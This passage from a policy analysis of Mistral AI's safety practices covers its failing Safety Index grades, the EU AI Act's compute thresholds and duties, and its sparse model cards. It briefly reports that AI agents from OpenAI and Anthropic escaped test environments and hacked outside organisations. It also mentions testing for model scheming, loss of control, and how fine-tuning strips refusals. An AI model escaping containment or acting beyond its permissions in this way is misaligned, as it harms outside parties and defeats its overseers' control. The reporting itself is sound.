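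Mistral could make a better argument, that its releases add little risk. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also publish weights, and an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. This may well have been true of most of Mistral's releases, but it depends on what the models can do, which someone has to test. Meta's framework provides for comparing each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones. Anthropic has committed to regular risk reports that consider how much its own systems add to the risk from everyone else's. Mistral could publish this kind of analysis, which would probably be favourable for its smaller models.

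### How the AI Safety Index graded Mistral

The harshest public verdict on Mistral comes from the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. The previous edition did not cover Mistral. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

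Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. They were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, five other academics (Robert Trager, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Yi Zeng and David Krueger), and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grades were meant to reflect absolute standards, regardless of company size. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

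Mistral came last with an F, scoring 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. DeepSeek (0.47) and xAI (0.65) also failed. Anthropic came first with only a C+ (2.66).

| Domain | Main evidence | Mistral | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testers, bug bounties | F | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | F | B- (Anthropic) |
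| Safety frameworks | published rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks | F | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities | F | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | company structure, protection of whistleblowers | F | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, policy positions | D- | B+ (Anthropic) |

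The individual grades are confidential, but at least one reviewer must have given Mistral more than an F in some of the domains it failed, because five scores of zero and a D- would average only about 0.12.

The institute found little evidence of risk assessment for Mistral Large 3. It looked for tests covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming by the model, and manipulation of people, and entered "Not Mentioned" for all five. It also found no public mention of outside testers before release. OpenAI, by contrast, gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to several specialist firms and to government institutes in Britain and the United States.

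All nine companies shared some of the gaps. None had independent experts review its safety evaluations of the model in question, and none ran a controlled trial on that model to see whether people could do more harm with it than without it.

To assess existential safety, the institute counted each company's publications on preventing extreme risks up to the end of May 2026. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and none from Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek or Z.ai. It also found no plan at Mistral for monitoring models used inside the company. In Mistral's favour, it noted that open weights give outside researchers deep access to the models. This access contributes to safety research, though providing it takes Mistral no extra effort.

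The institute had little to say about governance. Mistral is an ordinary for-profit company without the special structures that Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, and some reviewers found "not much to evaluate". Others noted that there were no reports of Mistral retaliating against whistleblowers.

The record of incidents was short too. It mentioned a hacking group that stole 450 repositories containing source code and training data and threatened to leak them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected.

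The institute recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve its weak benchmark results. It also described Mistral as the most dismissive of frontier risks among the nine companies.

### Do the grades measure safety or paperwork?

The first five domains in the table all depend on disclosure, though to different degrees. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice because it relies on public information. An F for risk assessment means that the reviewers saw no credible assessment. Mistral may have run tests without publishing the results, one of the two possibilities Röttger raised in 2023.

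Not replying to the survey made this problem worse for Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not reply either. The reviewers raised the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba slightly because those companies had dedicated safety teams. Z.ai had described its team in its survey response. Mistral also has a safety team, according to its job advertisements, but the institute's entry for the company does not mention one. Mistral could probably have earned a slightly better grade by answering a few questions, without changing its practices.

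Mistral did badly on the benchmarks, which come closer to measuring how the models behave. AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, based on regulations and company policies. Mistral's Large 3 scored 0.40, meaning it refused about 40% of them. The next-lowest scores were 0.77, for models from Google and xAI.

Mistral also ranks last on another benchmark, HELM Safety, but that ranking is less reliable. HELM Safety averages five tests, including a multiple-choice test of social bias that gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer. Large 3 scored 0.14 on that test, which is worse than guessing among three options, so it may often have answered in the wrong format. Google's model scored 0.00, but its published average is correct only if that zero is left out. Leaving out the bias test for every company raises Mistral's average from 0.67 to about 0.8, slightly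 above Z.ai's. Mistral still has the lowest score on HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists tricks for getting around its refusals.

These benchmarks mostly measure refusals, however, while a safety framework has to deal with dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses every question about viruses may still contain the knowledge to answer them, and with open weights anyone can train the refusals away. Large 3's low scores show that it is easy to misuse as it stands, but not how much harm a capable person could do with it.

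The institute is also an advocate, and its views affect what it measures. It campaigned for the AI Act to cover foundation models, while Mistral lobbied against this. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The existential safety domain is based on a level of concern that Mistral's leaders do not share. But if both domains are excluded, Mistral still has an F in each of the other four.

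Mistral's last place rests on one panel's judgement, whereas METR and the institute both recorded the missing framework. A second set of grades from an organisation with different views would help. SaferAI, a non-profit that ranks companies' published safety frameworks, supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for the index's section on those frameworks, but the institute's reviewers did all the scoring. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project, tracks safety research at leading developers, but the institute itself had to add Mistral's entry. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers Mistral but grades disclosure in general, and METR's list has no grades.

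### Whether a published framework makes a company safer

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a framework would do much good. xAI published one that defined catastrophe as more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave the company a failing grade overall, and its reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to release decisions.

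The leading companies have weakened their frameworks as well. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it would pause deployment or development if its safeguards were not ready. In the second version it wrote only that it might, and later versions contain no such commitment. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic has dropped its promise of a unilateral pause.

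These are good reasons not to treat a framework as proof of safety. But we know about the retreats only because the companies published the earlier versions. Employees, journalists and legislators can compare the old text with the new one and ask why it changed. Mistral has not published a framework, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison or even know whether it has one.

### What Mistral has said in reply

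Mistral gave no answer in the survey, so Mensch's general remarks are the closest thing to one. In May 2026 he told France 24, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, that "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." He was talking about military customers, and made the same argument about legitimacy as at the parliamentary inquiry, but he accepted that Mistral has a responsibility to "choose who we work with".

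This is a reasonable position for a contract with the French army, but it does not apply to open weights, because Mistral does not choose who downloads them. Unlike a ministry, an anonymous user signs no agreement and does not answer to a parliament. If Mistral's responsibility lies in choosing its customers, it can exercise that responsibility only once with open weights, when it decides whether to release them.

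Mistral's plan to have outsiders test Large 4 before it released the weights was a more practical reply, and the kind of step critics have been asking for. But the plan does not commit Mistral to doing the same for its next model, and outsiders also need to know what result would have led it to withhold the weights.

### A document that would meet the criticism

Mistral could begin by naming the severe harms it tests for, without copying Anthropic's long policy. The code of practice already lists four that developers of the most capable models must always consider: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the system. For each, Mistral would set a threshold that outsiders could check. Meta does this for some cyber risks with benchmark scores. A model that falls below a set score on simple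 challenges counts as moderate risk or lower, while one that passes goes on to harder tests.

The tests should use a version of the model without its refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI already test such "helpful-only" versions for some dangers. This matters more for Mistral, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. A good score for the version with refusals would be weak evidence of what people could do with the model a week after release.

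The document would then explain what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Besides releasing the weights or scrapping the model, Mistral could offer it only through its own servers, as it did with Medium 3, or give outside specialists more time to test it. The document should also name the person who makes the decision and state whether anyone can overrule them. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for allowing its leadership to override its safety advisers, and they could do so because OpenAI had published the rule.

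With each major release, Mistral would add a short report on the tests it ran, the results, the outside testers and its reasons for releasing the model. It could keep the most dangerous details private and share them with the French government, as the Seoul text allows. If Mistral believes its models are too far behind the frontier to need all this, a few pages would be enough, with the test results that support this belief and the score at which it would reconsider.

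## What the AI Act and the code of practice require Mistral to disclose

The AI Act falls between Mistral's position and that of Mistral's critics. It regulates the models themselves, which Mistral opposed in 2023, but it places more duties on developers of more capable models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, and developers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks and reduce them. These developers send most of their findings to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the public sees much less. The AI Office could therefore have a copy of Mistral's safety framework that critics are unable to read.

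The Act covers Mistral's open-weight models as well as those it keeps on its own servers, because both are placed on the European market. A developer places a model on that market when it first supplies it there as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free or supplied as a direct download.

### Four duties for every general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount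 of data. There are exceptions for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The developer of such a model has four duties, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- write technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask
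- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

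Only the training summary has to be public. It can help authors and publishers learn whether a developer used their work, but it reveals little about how the model could be misused. The evaluation results, which would interest safety researchers more, go into the technical documentation. None of the four duties requires a developer to test for severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

The second duty addresses the gap in knowledge between Mistral and its deployers. A small firm that builds a product on a Mistral model has a legal right to information about the model's limits, and it can complain to the AI Office, giving reasons, if it thinks Mistral has broken the rules. Mistral may still withhold trade secrets. It must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is on the market, including when it trains the model further after release.

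### Which Mistral licences qualify for the open-source exemption

The Act excuses developers from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Lawmakers reasoned that such a model is already fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

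The developer of an exempt model may disclose more to the public than to the regulator. The Commission expects the published usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and its limitations. Mistral's card for Large 3 lists some limitations, but it is up to the AI Office to judge whether a short card is clear and specific enough.

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have open weights and, under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses. A developer may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular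 users. Mistral could therefore ban work on weapons in an otherwise open licence and keep the exemption.

By these criteria, Apache 2.0 qualifies. Mistral also sells access to Large 3 on its own servers, but this does not disqualify the model, because customers can use the weights without buying anything. The Mistral Research License does not qualify, because the Commission gives a research-only restriction as an example of a disqualifying term. Medium 3 does not qualify either, because Mistral never released its weights.

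The modified MIT licences of 2026 probably fail too. The one for Medium 3.5 makes an exception for companies with large revenue. The guidelines do not list revenue among their examples of disqualifying licence terms, but they do say that a developer is charging for a model if it offers free academic use and requires payment for use "over a certain scale". The licence for Large 4 requires a separate agreement from firms that sell hosted access to models, which is very close to the Commission's example of a separate licence for specific uses.

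If this reading is right, Mistral gave up the exemption for its largest model when it moved from Apache 2.0 to the new terms. The AI Office can ask for Large 4's evaluation results even if the model poses no systemic risk, whereas it could ask for Large 3's only if that model posed one.

### How much training it takes to reach 10^25 operations

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total.

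A simple formula gives the approximate compute for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for that token count.

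Mistral says Large 4 has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At six operations per active parameter, training takes 294 billion operations per token and reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. Large 2 has only 123 billion parameters but uses all of them for every token, so it reaches the threshold after about 14 trillion tokens.

| Model | Open-source exemption | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
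|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | no: research use only | 14 trillion |
| Mistral Medium 3 | no: weights not released | size not disclosed |
| Mistral Large 3 | yes, unless it poses systemic risk | 41 trillion |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | probably not: revenue restriction | 13 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | probably not: restriction on hosting firms | 34 trillion |

The token figures are estimates from the formula, and the one for Medium 3.5 assumes that the model uses all its parameters for each token. An outsider also needs to know how much text Mistral used to judge whether it crossed the threshold, and other developers' figures offer a rough guide. Meta reported training Llama 3.1, released the day before Large 2, on more than 15 trillion tokens. If Mistral used 15 trillion for Large 2, training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion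 tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. With that much text, Large 4 would also come to about 1.1 × 10^25, Large 3 would fall slightly short at 0.9 × 10^25, and Medium 3.5 would be far over at 2.8 × 10^25. Medium 3.5 quite possibly used the most compute of these three models.

The hardware also allows an estimate of compute. Le Recul, a French site that reviews AI products, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips. The number of chips is of little use without their type and the length of the training run, but plausible assumptions narrow the range. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips might sustain between 0.4 × 10^15 and 1 × 10^15 operations per second in training, depending on the generation. At these rates, 3,800 of them would take roughly one to two and a half months to perform 10^25 operations. Developers often train models of this size for two months or more, so Large 4 probably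 crossed the threshold, though neither method is conclusive.

Le Recul also puts Large 4's active parameters at 52 billion, instead of Mistral's 49 billion. The higher figure would lower the number of tokens needed only slightly, to 32 trillion.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model, so later training also counts toward the threshold. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). If Mistral used the whole cluster for those three weeks, it would have added between 3 and 7 × 10^24 operations, a large share of the threshold, though it may well have used much less.

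### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

The Act relies on Mistral to report when its models reach the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate falls below 10^25 has to keep counting, since extra training could later take the model over the threshold.

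The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. The AI Office should therefore have this figure for any model over the threshold, while outsiders can only estimate it from information about chips and tokens.

When notifying the Commission, a developer can also argue that its model should not be classified this way. Mistral would have a reasonable case for some models. The Commission expects the bar for "the most advanced models" to rise as capabilities improve, and in 2026 a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations can still be well behind the leading ones. Mistral would have to provide the evidence itself, which could include benchmark results and details such as the model's size and training data. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

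Mistral would have to explain to the Commission why Large 4 is not among the most advanced models, and its own publicity could make that harder. The company describes Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and as the best open model for cybersecurity. That is a weaker claim than matching the most advanced models, some of which are closed, but Mensch went further when he compared Mistral's models with Mythos.

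The Commission does not accept that filters or other safeguards take a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the developer still has to keep checking that they work. Mistral would also have to meet the heavier duties while it contested the classification. Those duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and they end only if the Commission accepts Mistral's argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and reach. Under one criterion, which dates from the Spanish compromise draft of 2023, a model is presumed to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company that sells mainly to businesses might meet this test before a laboratory with a more capable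 but little-used model. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and it must give new reasons.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list could show whether Mistral's Large 4 or Medium 3.5 is classified as having systemic risk. The Commission does not appear to have published one, and it is unclear whether Mistral has notified the Commission of any such model or successfully argued that one should not be classified this way.

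### What Mistral accepted by signing the code

The Act describes the duties in broad terms. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a developer can carry them out. Its transparency chapter provides a form for the technical documentation and the information for other companies. The copyright chapter sets out practical steps for meeting the duty to have a copyright policy, such as obeying websites' instructions to automated crawlers. The third chapter, on safety and security, covers systemic risk.

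The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral AI among 21 organisations that signed the code, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Developers can sign only some of the chapters, and xAI is listed separately because it signed only the one on safety. It has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list.

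Signing the code gives Mistral some practical advantages. The Commission will mainly check whether a signatory follows the code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine if the company has carried out its commitments. A developer that hasn't signed has to explain how its own methods satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models. But a signatory can still break the law. Only compliance with harmonised standards, the European technical standards that will eventually replace the code, creates a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties.

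Mistral signed the code's safety chapter, but the chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. If none of Mistral's models is in this class, signing does not oblige the company to write a safety framework, though the Act allows smaller developers to adopt the same measures voluntarily. Mistral also promised at Seoul to publish a framework. That promise had its own definition of frontier AI and did not depend on the threshold of 10^25 operations, so Mistral could comply fully with the code without keeping it.

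### From the safety framework to incident reports

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer of a model with systemic risk has four duties beyond the ordinary documentation. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The code's safety chapter sets out a sequence of documents and decisions for carrying out these duties.

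The developer first writes a safety framework for the whole company. The framework defines tiers for each severe risk, such as levels of hacking skill, and describes the safeguards the developer would need when a model reached each tier. The developer also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

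The framework must also state who is responsible for these risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the system works. Those responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Mistral has a safety team, but the code would also require the company's management bodies to ensure that the team has adequate resources.

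The code leaves developers considerable freedom. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final version contains less detail than earlier drafts about what a framework must include and relies more on general principles. One developer might set a precise test score that triggers new safeguards, while another might describe its tiers vaguely. The AI Office will have to decide whether the vague description is good enough.

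The developer then assesses the particular model. It must consider the four severe harms that the code names, including CBRN weapons and loss of control, and also look for other systemic risks. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, and compares the results with the tiers in its framework. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. Independent testers must also evaluate the model, unless the developer can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or has looked for qualified testers and found none.

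Mistral could find it hard to satisfy this part of the code with open weights. Safeguards must be robust against people who try to defeat them, including by further training, and the developer must take into account how it distributes the model. Refusals alone would probably not be enough, because further training can remove them. If tests of the model without refusals showed that it gave substantial help with a nerve agent, Mistral would probably need to withhold the weights or remove the knowledge from the model. If the tests showed that it gave no more help than a search engine, Mistral could release the model and use the results to explain why.

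The developer must then send the AI Office a model report that brings together the assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report on time. If Large 4 is in the class, its report would show what Mistral tested during the three weeks before it released the weights.

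| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office | within five business days of the developer confirming it |
| Model report | AI Office | by the time the model goes on the market |
| First report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

After release, the developer must watch for serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Learning this could take Mistral much longer when the weights are open, because it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

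Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty also covers serious security breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including the theft of parameters. The theft of Mistral's source code and training data may not have qualified, because the company said its core systems were unaffected. If the theft had involved a model with systemic risk, Mistral would have had to decide within days whether it qualified, and could have reported it to the AI Office without telling the public.

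Public summaries are the weakest part of the scheme. A developer has to publish a shortened version of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary of a model report if the model is about as safe as one already on the market, or safer. A required summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but the code sets no deadline for publishing it.

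There is a reasonable case for keeping a report confidential where it explains exactly how to get dangerous help from a model. The case is much weaker for withholding the score that would stop a release or the names of outside testers. The code allows Mistral to publish both, but a company that would rather not could argue that it doesn't have to.

Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a confidential safety framework, even though it has not published one.

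### When the duties apply and what Mistral risks

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

Large 2 and Medium 3 belong to this older group. Large 3, released in December 2025, does not, so Mistral should already have a training summary and a copyright policy for it. The Commission counts from the start of the main training run, so a new version number does not determine which deadline applies. If Mistral built Medium 3.5 by further training an older model, it might argue that the later deadline applies. But it would then have to add the compute from both stages, which would make it harder to stay below 10^25 FLOP.

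The training summaries are the easiest part of Mistral's compliance for outsiders to check, because anyone can look for one and compare it with the AI Office's template. Until the AI Office acts, the public cannot tell whether the technical documentation is complete and accurate, or whether it exists at all.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to notify it of a model above the threshold, among other breaches.

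The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and recall a model. A recall would work well against a model that Mistral keeps on its own servers. If the weights are open, the Commission could make Mistral remove the download page and stop offering the model to customers, but copies already downloaded would remain. Evaluating a model before release is much more useful, and the AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training.

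People who modify an open model do not usually take over its developer's duties, because they become providers, the Act's word for developers that place models on the market, only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the guidelines, this depends mainly on how much compute the modification takes. Someone can often remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and these rules would then not require them to assess the altered version's risks. Mistral is therefore the only company with a duty to consider such changes before they happen.

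The Digital Omnibus of 2026 changed little of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. In its white paper, Mistral had asked the EU to define the thresholds for systemic risk, but the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, with the Omnibus amendments, still has the figure of 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, for example if better algorithms make compute a poor guide to capability.

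Mistral wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI. Oddly, makers of high-risk applications gained a year or more to comply, while Mistral's own duties as a developer stayed in place.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the regulator, writes that he found the office very cooperative before August. He thinks it now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the thresholds and to have prepared their documents. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties in Article 55. It is unclear whether Mistral received a request and, if so, which version.

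The best-known inquiries concern American companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This first case is difficult because the agents escaped from test environments, and it is uncertain how far the Act covers a model in testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. There is no public sign of a similar inquiry into Mistral.

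This is weak evidence of whether Mistral complies. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has reason to start with companies whose models have caused visible incidents. It may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

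In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute figures and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. If Mistral counted 0.9 × 10^25 operations for a model and the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, the model would wrongly fall below the threshold and Mistral would escape every duty to test it for severe risks. No outsider could establish the error from the weights alone.

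The AI Office would need training records to check such a count, which it can demand. It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers, so an employee who knew that Mistral had left a training run out of its total could report the omission.

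## What Mistral's model cards say and leave out

Anything Mistral has sent the AI Office is confidential, so outsiders who want to know about a model's safety usually start with its model card. The cards for the models before Large 4 explain quite well what the models consist of and how to run them, but they contain almost no safety information. They include no results from tests for harmful behaviour and don't describe any way a model could hurt someone.

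### The cards for Large 3, Small 4 and Medium 3.5

The table compares three models that Mistral released between December 2025 and April 2026. Small 4, from March 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The column for Medium 3.5 is based on Mistral's entry in Nvidia's model catalogue, which keeps some of Mistral's wording and links to the company's model card.

| | Large 3 | Small 4 | Medium 3.5 (Nvidia's catalogue) |
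|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 675 billion parameters, 41 billion active | 119 billion parameters, 6.5 billion active | 128 billion parameters, all active |
| Training hardware | 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips | not given | not given |
| Training data | not given | not given | "Undisclosed" |
| Capability tests | charts against models of similar size | charts and some figures against other models | not given |
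| Safety tests | none | none | none |
| Known limits | three, on performance and deployment | none | none |
| Misuse | one line on other people's rights | the same line | general advice from Nvidia |

Mistral published capability results for Medium 3.5. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* reports that the model scored 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In the same results, it was far behind Anthropic's Claude on simulated banking tasks.

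Mistral AI gives useful technical details about Large 3, which combines a language model with 673 billion parameters and a much smaller component for reading images. It also discloses the number and type of chips, which helps outsiders estimate training compute. If each H200 sustained 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second, 3,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so Large 3 may have stayed below it.

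Much of the rest of the card explains how to use the model. It recommends roughly square images and a low "temperature", the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. It also includes a sample program that shows the model a video-game battle and asks for its next move. The three limitations are that specialised models reason better, that others handle images better, and that Large 3 is difficult to deploy. These could help a buyer choose a model, but they would not help a bank or a hospital decide what to guard against.

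The line on misuse forbids using the model in a way that violates a third party's rights, including intellectual property rights. It does not mention weapons, malware or fraud. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* repeats the line but lists no limitations. The card also recommends Small 4 for fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a customer's task, but does not warn that fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals.

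Mistral wants deployers to choose their own guardrails, but a card like this gives them no starting point. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for choosing models for the German public sector, makes the general point that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model.

### What OpenAI published about a similar model

On its card for Small 4, Mistral compares the model with gpt-oss-120b, a model of about 117 billion parameters that OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. The two have almost the same design, and both contain 128 experts and use four for each token. Both are licensed under Apache 2.0.

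OpenAI's model card, by contrast, reports how often the model produced forbidden content, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), how often it invented facts, and whether its answers showed social bias. OpenAI also trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate a skilled attacker who had downloaded the weights. That version did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Outside experts reviewed the method, and the card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI followed and which it rejected.

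OpenAI then compared the biology results with those of existing open models and concluded that its release would probably add little. Mistral's cards contain no such comparison.

OpenAI chose what to report, and readers have to trust it about the rest. It described its training data only as "trillions of tokens" covering a few broad subjects, though it said it had filtered out some dangerous biological material. Mistral's silence about its data is fairly ordinary. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

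Other companies also say little about safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. OpenAI's card shows what a developer of open-weight models can publish, but few others have matched it.

### What Microsoft and Nvidia record

Companies that resell Mistral's models list them in catalogues with standard forms. Microsoft's *Mistral Large 24.11*, an entry on its Azure cloud service, describes a November 2024 update of Large 2. The entry contains the phrase "The provider has not supplied this information" 17 times, including in the fields for safety techniques, safety evaluations, known limitations and training. Microsoft last updated the entry in October 2025, almost a year after the model came out.

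A field in Microsoft's form may be blank only because nobody filled it in, even though the information exists. The acceptable use field is also blank, although Mistral's terms of service contain rules on prohibited uses, and so is the performance field, although Mistral publishes benchmark scores for its models. The blank safety fields still matter because Mistral's own cards do not provide the missing information. Microsoft reduces the risk for its customers by passing prompts and answers through its own content filters by default, but people who download the weights do not get these filters.

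Mistral AI's entry for Large 3 in Nvidia's catalogue lists the collection, labelling and properties of both the training and testing data as "Undisclosed". Nvidia advises developers to check that the model suits their industry and to deal with unforeseen misuse, so this work again falls to the deployer.

The entry reports many capability results but no safety results. Mistral compared the base version of Large 3 with Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model, on five benchmarks, and Large 3 did worse on three. On a test of short factual questions, Large 3 scored 23.8 and Kimi K2 26.0. Mistral evidently will publish results in which a competitor does better, so embarrassment alone can't explain the lack of safety results.

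### Mistral's 18 points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

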